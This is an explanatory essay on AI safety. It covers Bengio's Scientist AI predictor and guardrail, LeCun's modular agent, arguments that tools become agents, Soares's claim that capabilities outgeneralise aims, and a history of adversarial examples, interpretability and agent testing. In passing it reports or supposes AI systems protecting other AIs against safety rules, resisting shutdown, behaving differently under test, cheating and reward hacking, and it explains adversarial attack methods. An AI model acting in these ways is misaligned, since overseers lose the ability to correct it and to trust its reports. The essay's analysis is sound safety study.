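Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a stricter design called Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates whether statements are true and has no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that today's training gives models goals that nobody specified. Models learn to imitate people, so they may also imitate human drives. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions models that broke safety rules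 to protect other AI systems. This did nothing for the user's goal, so it might be an imitated drive.

The predictor and an ordinary language model treat text differently. Suppose a mayor says that a bridge is safe. A language model learns to continue the speech as a mayor would. Software converts the speech for the predictor into the statement "the mayor said that the bridge is safe", which is certainly true. "The bridge is safe" becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the predictor estimates its probability as part of explaining why the mayor spoke.

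Say the bridge had a 90% chance of being safe before the speech. The mayor, who faces an election, would call it safe 95% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the speech is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.91

The speech hardly changes the estimate, because the mayor would probably have made it anyway. If an engineer who calls unsafe bridges safe only 10% of the time said the bridge was safe, the probability would rise to 99%.

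Training uses a fixed set of such statements and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone reads an answer. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the predictor on that basis. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise those odds from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, their natural logarithm would increase by 2.3. If the limit on that increase were 1, the system would return no prediction.

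Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* · *R*

When all possible predictors are grouped by their training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

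The bound is reassuring only if *R* and *C* are both small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this less formally. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan required 30 wrong safety verdicts, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. But a network's mistakes are seldom independent. One general error, for instance about what makes a chemical toxic, could cause all 30. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so any concentration on dangerous predictors would be accidental.

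The proposal was still mostly a design in 2026. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that converts text into statements must achieve, but don't provide a finished method. Their argument excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

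Yann LeCun's design includes planning and goals from the start, each in its own module. In a 2022 paper, he proposed an agent with perception, world-model, cost and actor modules. Designers fix one part of the cost module, and another part is trained to predict future costs. LeCun argued that designers could build safety rules into the cost, so that the system could act only on plans that satisfied them.

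| Design | Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Service | A bounded task | A translation, a design or a list of options |
| Bengio | Predictor | A statement and its context | The probability that the statement is true |
| Bengio | Guardrail | A proposed answer or action | Permission or refusal |
| LeCun | Perception | Sensor readings | An estimate of the state of the world |
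| LeCun | World model | That estimate and a possible action | The predicted next state |
| LeCun | Cost | A state | A number, lower for better states |
| LeCun | Actor | Predicted states and their costs | The cheapest sequence of actions it has found |

Meta tested part of LeCun's design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned to predict video from more than a million hours of footage, then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from 62 hours of recordings. A person gave it a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system used its world model to predict the results of possible movements and chose those whose predicted result was closest to the picture. Meta reported that the robot arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This was good evidence for the world model but not for the safety of the cost module, because the cost measured only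 how far the predicted result was from the picture. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, but the leading agents of 2026 were still language models.

### Why tools become agents

Drexler's and Bengio's proposals both depend on people not turning the predictor into an agent. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will. He takes the idea of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as an example. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent does the same calculation and then takes the action. Only the last step differs, so removing the human from it takes little work.

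There is a strong economic reason to do so. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, making the rest of the process *s* times faster speeds up the whole by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

When *h* is one half, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. A trading firm with a person approving every order would therefore lose to one without. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first the human chose most of the moves, but eventually human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, lost more games.

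Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which part of a picture to inspect and how long to think. It can also choose to do nothing, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. The results on Humanity's Sixth Sense support his argument even for perception, since models did much better when they could crop and re-examine the pictures.

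However, a predictor could be free to enlarge a picture without being free to pursue a goal in the world. Defenders of tool AI can also note that language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text. But the models planned reliably only after developers added reinforcement learning, which supports Gwern's view that hard problems need it.

A tool may even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve something with the available resources. The AI is the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it run the project. The user could refuse, but would be giving up the plan the tool rated highest.

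Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. This shows that a policy of holding back goals would probably need rules that bind everyone, not that the policy would be bad.

Bengio's partial answer is to use the predictor alongside agents instead of replacing them. In *AI Safety*'s example, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor estimates what would happen. As a guardrail, the predictor can check far more actions than a person can, which reduces the burden of supervision that Gwern describes. However, *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model able to veto any harmful action would have to forecast human society as well as the physical world.

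### Adding a planner to a predictor

An accurate predictor also makes an agent easier to build. A programmer could turn one into a simple planner with this procedure:

1. List the possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is to be achieved after each one.
3. Take the action with the highest probability, observe the result and start again.

The predictor supplies all the knowledge, and the programmer can type any sentence as the goal. Looking five steps ahead takes a lot of computation if the program tries every action, since 20 possible actions at each step give 3.2 million sequences. If a language model narrows the choice to three sensible actions at each step, only 243 sequences remain. Schema, the harness for ARC-AGI-3, combined prediction and search in a similar way.

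*LLMs as a planning overhang* therefore suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on tools that plan. It argues that if developers had built agents first, the early ones would have planned badly and caused only small problems. If predictors come first, the first system with a harmful goal can immediately use them to plan. Improving a predictor to human level also helps such a system more than it helps people, who can already plan at that level.

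Events have partly confirmed this. Within a few years, developers turned language models into capable agents that had broad knowledge from the start. But these agents did not go straight from harmless to dangerous. GPT-4 and its early successors were poor at long tasks, so people had some time with weak agents. A world model may also be less useful to a planner than its ordinary accuracy suggests. The planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, and an action may rank first only because the prediction is wrong, just as a search for high-scoring answers can find ones that a reward model scores too highly.

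The main concern with Bengio's proposal is who can use the predictor without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to approve every answer before release, but anyone with a copy of the predictor could skip that step. Their proof is about goals that arise inside the predictor, so it doesn't apply to a goal that someone adds afterwards.

### What corrects an aim

The pessimistic argument is that planning will outrun objectives even if developers try to prevent it. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), states it in terms of how well different things generalise, meaning how well they carry over to situations unlike the training. His argument has three premises:

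1. Training on many different tasks teaches the same general lessons about how to reason and plan.
2. No similar process leads a system towards the aims its developers want.
3. As the system gets better at planning, it abandons habits that were meant to keep it safe.

Suppose two kitchen robots start with different estimates of the chance that reaching past the kettle will tip it over. One starts at 1% and the other at 50%, and each gives its initial estimate as much weight as ten observations. Both then see 100 attempts, ten of which tip the kettle over. The first robot's estimate becomes (0.1 + 10) / 110, or about 9%, and the second's becomes (5 + 10) / 110, or about 14%. The two estimates are now much closer to each other and to the observed rate of 10%.

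Suppose one robot's objective subtracts 50 points for a spill and the other's subtracts none. After the same 100 attempts, both robots have learned how often kettles tip over but not whether it matters, so the penalties are still 50 and 0. Soares calls the objective a free parameter because good reasoning works equally well with almost any aim.

He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually led to offspring. When humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their aim. Their abilities carried over to a new environment, but the link between their desires and reproduction largely broke.

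Critics reply that developers have much finer control than evolution did. Natural selection could favour some genes over others, but it couldn't adjust a brain after each decision or prepare humans in advance for the invention of condoms. Developers can adjust every weight after each batch of examples and test the model before release. Soares accepts that human foresight improves the odds, but not that it solves the problem. Some critics also doubt that the link broke at all, since humans have reproduced successfully enough to number more than eight billion.

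To explain why safe habits might disappear, Soares imagines a laboratory that trains a system in many games. The system learns to let certain characters switch it off, to avoid stripping the landscape of resources, to answer moral questions correctly, and not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely. When its abilities suddenly improve, it still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with any aim, but it stops letting the characters switch it off, because staying on helps with nearly any aim.

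One reply is that human feedback corrects aims just as accidents correct beliefs. If a person objects to every spill, training can teach the robot to avoid spills. Rates of misconduct have fallen in Anthropic's sandbox tests, which suggests that such training works, at least for the behaviour that developers measure. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the opposite case to Soares's, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and suggests that the disagreement is partly about supervision. Corrections are more likely to work while people are watching a system than after it starts learning and acting alone.

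But feedback depends on people noticing the problem and being able to respond. Yudkowsky's wishing machine has a button that users can press if they regret a wish. The machine avoids any future in which somebody presses the button, but this doesn't always prevent the harm they would regret. In the story, a burning beam kills the user just before they reach the button. A model that behaves better when its inputs look like a test creates a much milder version of the same problem, because its testers see fewer of the actions they would want to correct.

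The record up to December 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Planning improved very quickly in 2026 without making Anthropic's models behave worse on its sandbox test, whereas Soares would have expected alignment to fail during a sudden leap in ability. But Soares was writing about systems that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, and none of the tests involved one. He expects little further warning, so he concedes that people who doubt his argument may go on doubting it until it is too late. For the same reason, good results from today's models can hardly count against it.

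The narrower claim that planning improves more reliably than objectives has better support. Developers have found a general way to improve planning on tasks with checkable answers, but no equally general way to improve objectives. Bengio's proposal is partly an attempt to avoid Soares's free parameter. The data and the initial assumptions determine one correct probability for each statement, so the predictor's target leaves no room for a choice of objectives.

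### When one network does everything

All three arguments assume that knowledge, planning and aims can advance separately. They are different modules in LeCun's design, but a language-model agent uses the same weights to describe the scene, choose the next step and determine what it does when nobody has given it a goal.

In 2016, Alexander doubted the separation. He noted that areas for sensation and motivation are mixed throughout the brain, and that seeing and deciding go wrong in similar ways. For example, a grey shape looks white against a dark background, just as a mediocre option looks good beside worse ones. These similarities suggest that the brain sees and decides in the same way, but they don't prove it.

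Whether a language model's output is a prediction or a choice depends on how people use it. The same words are a forecast of how a text might continue if a person reads them, but an action if the software around the model, called a harness, runs them as a command. One commenter on Barnett's essay therefore attributed agency to the harness and the repeated use of the model, rather than to the model alone. Removing the harness would remove much of that agency, but not any drives the model had learned to imitate.

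Training also changes several parts at once. The automatic checks that made DeepSeek-R1-Zero better at reasoning also seem to have made it more likely to cheat. The rewards that improve a system's planning can therefore also shape its objectives. This weakens the claim that objectives stand still while planning improves, but it doesn't make the outcome any safer.

Separate modules don't guarantee separate functions either. MuZero's world model could omit anything irrelevant to winning, but a new objective might require the omitted details. Conversely, a cost module's rule against hurting people works only if the perception module can recognise a person and an injury, so even a hand-written objective depends on learned concepts.

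Bengio's original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), instead divides learning into two tasks. The system first learns which theories explain the observations, then learns to answer questions from those theories, possibly using simulated data. A single network could in principle do both. Safety depends on neither task rewarding the system for changing the world, so the training signal matters more to the separation than the number of networks.

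Researchers can sometimes measure parts separately even when they can't build them separately. They can test perception by giving a model a better description of a picture, and planning by giving it a better search procedure, but they have no equally simple way to replace its objective. They can tell the model to follow different rules, but if its behaviour improves, the cause could be a different aim, a better understanding of the task or a response to signs that it is being watched.

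## The order in which safety methods were developed

Most safety methods appeared soon after the systems they were meant for. A deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. Within about a year, researchers had found a serious weakness in such networks and begun to work out what their inner layers detect. Methods for learning people's preferences, examining language models and testing agents on long tasks came later, as the systems they applied to became good enough to study.

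### Changing a label without visibly changing the picture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. For every picture they tried, they found a change too small for a person to notice. The network that had won ImageNet labelled altered pictures of a school bus and a white dog "ostrich". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

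The tailored changes reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Networks with other designs, or trained on different examples, also mislabelled some of the digits with tailored changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick way to compute the change. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, as training does, their method adjusts the picture to increase it:

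*x* ← *x* + ε · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is one brightness value, *L* is the error and ε is a small fixed amount. The sign is +1 if raising the value would increase the error and −1 if lowering it would. In their best-known example, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) reports that the network classified the picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence before the change and as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after it.

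Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a network's score for "panda" exceeds its score for "gibbon" by 3, which gives "panda" a probability of 95% if these are the only options. Suppose also that this lead is a weighted sum of 150,528 brightness values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.007 in the harmful direction changes the lead by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

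"Panda" now trails by 7.5, and its probability is below 0.1%. If the directions were random, the increases and decreases would nearly cancel out and the lead would typically change by only about 0.03.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. It found that a network's response changed slope more often along the direction of the attack than along random directions, whereas a weighted sum's slope would not change at all.

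Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is made of 3,072 numbers. They estimated that real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the pictures an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of those pictures look like noise to people. The set is so large that almost every possible picture is close to one in it, so a small change is enough to make the network see a cat. More robust networks had smaller sets, which fits this explanation, but a correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish the cause.

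The weakness also affected systems that act. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) found that slight changes to the input made agents trained by reinforcement learning perform much worse. In the video game Pong, for example, an agent moved its paddle down when it should have moved it up.

### Reading an image network

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus traced the activity of units in a network back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the second layer responded to corners, some in the third to textures such as mesh, some in the fourth to dogs' faces, and some in the fifth to whole objects. The pictures also showed that the early layers of the ImageNet winner captured little medium-sized detail, so Zeiler and Fergus used smaller grids of weights and moved them in smaller steps, which improved accuracy.

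In the paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also found that random combinations of units seemed to have meanings as clear as those of single units. This suggested that researchers should look for patterns of activity across a whole layer.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons and connections of InceptionV1, an image network from Google. They identified neurons that detect curves at particular angles and traced how the network builds them from simpler line detectors. To test their explanation, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. But one neuron responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

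### Preferences, language models and agents

The table compares the main methods with the systems available at the time.

| Date | Systems that researchers could study | Safety method |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Networks that label photographs | Finding adversarial examples and picturing what layers detect |
| 2017 | Networks that learn games and simulated movements | Learning a reward from human comparisons |
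| 2020 | Well-studied image networks | Tracing how features connect |
| 2022 | Large language models | Using human comparisons to train assistants |
| 2023–2024 | Chatbots | Finding features inside language models |
| 2024–2026 | Agents that use tools | Testing agents on tasks that take people hours or days |

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They used a simulation because deep reinforcement learning then worked mainly in games and simulators. OpenAI first tried human comparisons on language models in 2019, and in 2022 used them to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline of the field, counts 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of that growth is probably not safety research, since the method had become a standard way of making a product.

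The organisation that became METR started in 2022. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, it tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without help, and found that the model could not. In November 2024 METR published research-engineering tasks that human experts had worked on for eight hours, and in March 2025 it introduced the time horizon measure.

Reward learning fits this pattern least well. Researchers were already trying to infer a reward from behaviour in 2000, long before deep networks could control a robot or play a video game.

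### How many papers there were

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It uses a map that groups papers by their citations, and counts 15,197 papers in eight relevant groups.

| Subject | Papers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 4,406 were in a group almost entirely about adversarial examples |
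| Interpretability | 5,004 | Making networks easier to understand, or extracting rules from them |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Mostly robots learning from people |

Adversarial examples therefore accounted for at least 29% of the papers. The count doesn't separate images from speech or text, but the most cited papers on robustness and interpretability were about image networks. The search method may have exaggerated the share. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift", the term for conditions that differ from the training data, because researchers use it so widely. Some of the papers they counted also had little to do with safety.

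A later survey, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading conferences. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The survey used a much narrower definition of safety, so robustness's early lead rests on only 105 papers over three years. Still, two quite different counting methods put robustness first in the early years.

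By 2026 the conference total included 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness, but only 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities. The last figure understates the amount of work on agents, because organisations such as METR publish much of their work as reports rather than conference papers.

### Finding features, from pictures to plans

Interpretability methods carried over well from image networks to language models once researchers had a way to deal with superposition. A layer in either kind of network produces a list of numbers, so researchers can look for patterns in those numbers whether the input was a photograph or a sentence.

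Suppose a cat's face activates only the first of two neurons, a wheel activates only the second, and the front of a car activates both. The first neuron alone can't distinguish a cat from a car. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds each pattern of activity from as few of them as it can. When both neurons are active, it uses "front of a car" rather than "cat's face" plus "wheel", because one feature is enough. This is wrong for the occasional picture of a cat beside a wheel.

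Anthropic used this method on a very small language model in 2023, and in 2024 used it to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Gorton (2024) then applied the method to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors missing from the earlier set.

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers used related tools to study planning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence of planning, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it.

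The tools still give only a partial view. The same researchers reported satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Also in March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made work on them a lower priority. By 2026 Anthropic was also examining models' internal activity when auditing them for awareness of being tested. These methods have become useful for studying planning, but finding a feature for "rabbit" is much easier than finding out what a model is trying to achieve over a week's work.

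### Why robustness remained unsolved

The most successful defence, adversarial training, adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise instead hardly helped.

Many other defences only hid the weakness, some by making it hard to calculate which way to change each pixel. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that this fails because an attacker can train a similar network, find adversarial examples for that one, and use them on the original. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers defeated ten detection methods, then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, then thirteen more published by 2020.

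Progress is still slow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. In the usual test, an attacker may change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top model on the main leaderboard in June 2026 was still one from 2024, which labels about 74% of the attacked pictures correctly. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust networks scored 4.8 to 7.8 points lower on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

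*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people score about 90% on attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer match their labels, so a perfect score is not the right target. It estimates that reaching 90% with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

Language models that accept images have the same weakness. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, traces it to the image encoder and finds that using encoders trained on adversarial images reduces it substantially.

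Text brings further difficulties. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat should still be labelled "cat". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attackers of language models can write anything they like, and that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. People still find better attacks than automatic searches do, which makes it hard for developers to train against the worst case.

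Their full title, which says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", overstates their argument. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see little improvement against the most determined attackers. An agent that reads web pages and runs commands for days receives far more unfamiliar inputs than a program that labels photographs, so the unsolved problem matters more now than it did in 2013.

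### Whether methods for planning systems came late

Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems, and there is a reasonable case that it did. Some of those problems were already well known. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, listed reward hacking and harmful side effects. The same year, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. In 2017 DeepMind published a set of tiny grid worlds that tested for these kinds of faults, and two standard reinforcement learning agents did badly on them. Researchers could have built many more such tests with few resources.

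In 2017, OpenAI made the opposite case, recommending adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. It wrote that the hardest problem was how to get agents to behave as intended when they are much more intelligent than people. Nobody had such an agent to test. An agent in a grid world can exploit a badly chosen reward, but it can't read the rules, consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway. The 2023 test of GPT-4 illustrates the difficulty, because a model that can't carry out a long plan provides little evidence about how it would behave if it could.

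Some researchers tried to develop safety methods before the relevant technology existed. MIRI turned to the mathematics of idealised agents in 2013, but *A genealogy of AI safety* records little activity in that field after 2021. In 2024, MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. This is only weak evidence that such work can't succeed, since few people attempted it.

Researchers could have studied reward hacking in simple agents much more from 2016 onward, but paper counts suggest they chose to put more effort into adversarial examples. They could not test how a capable agent behaves over a day's work until such agents existed, around 2025. Even then, the tests fell behind, because METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models of 2026 reliably.
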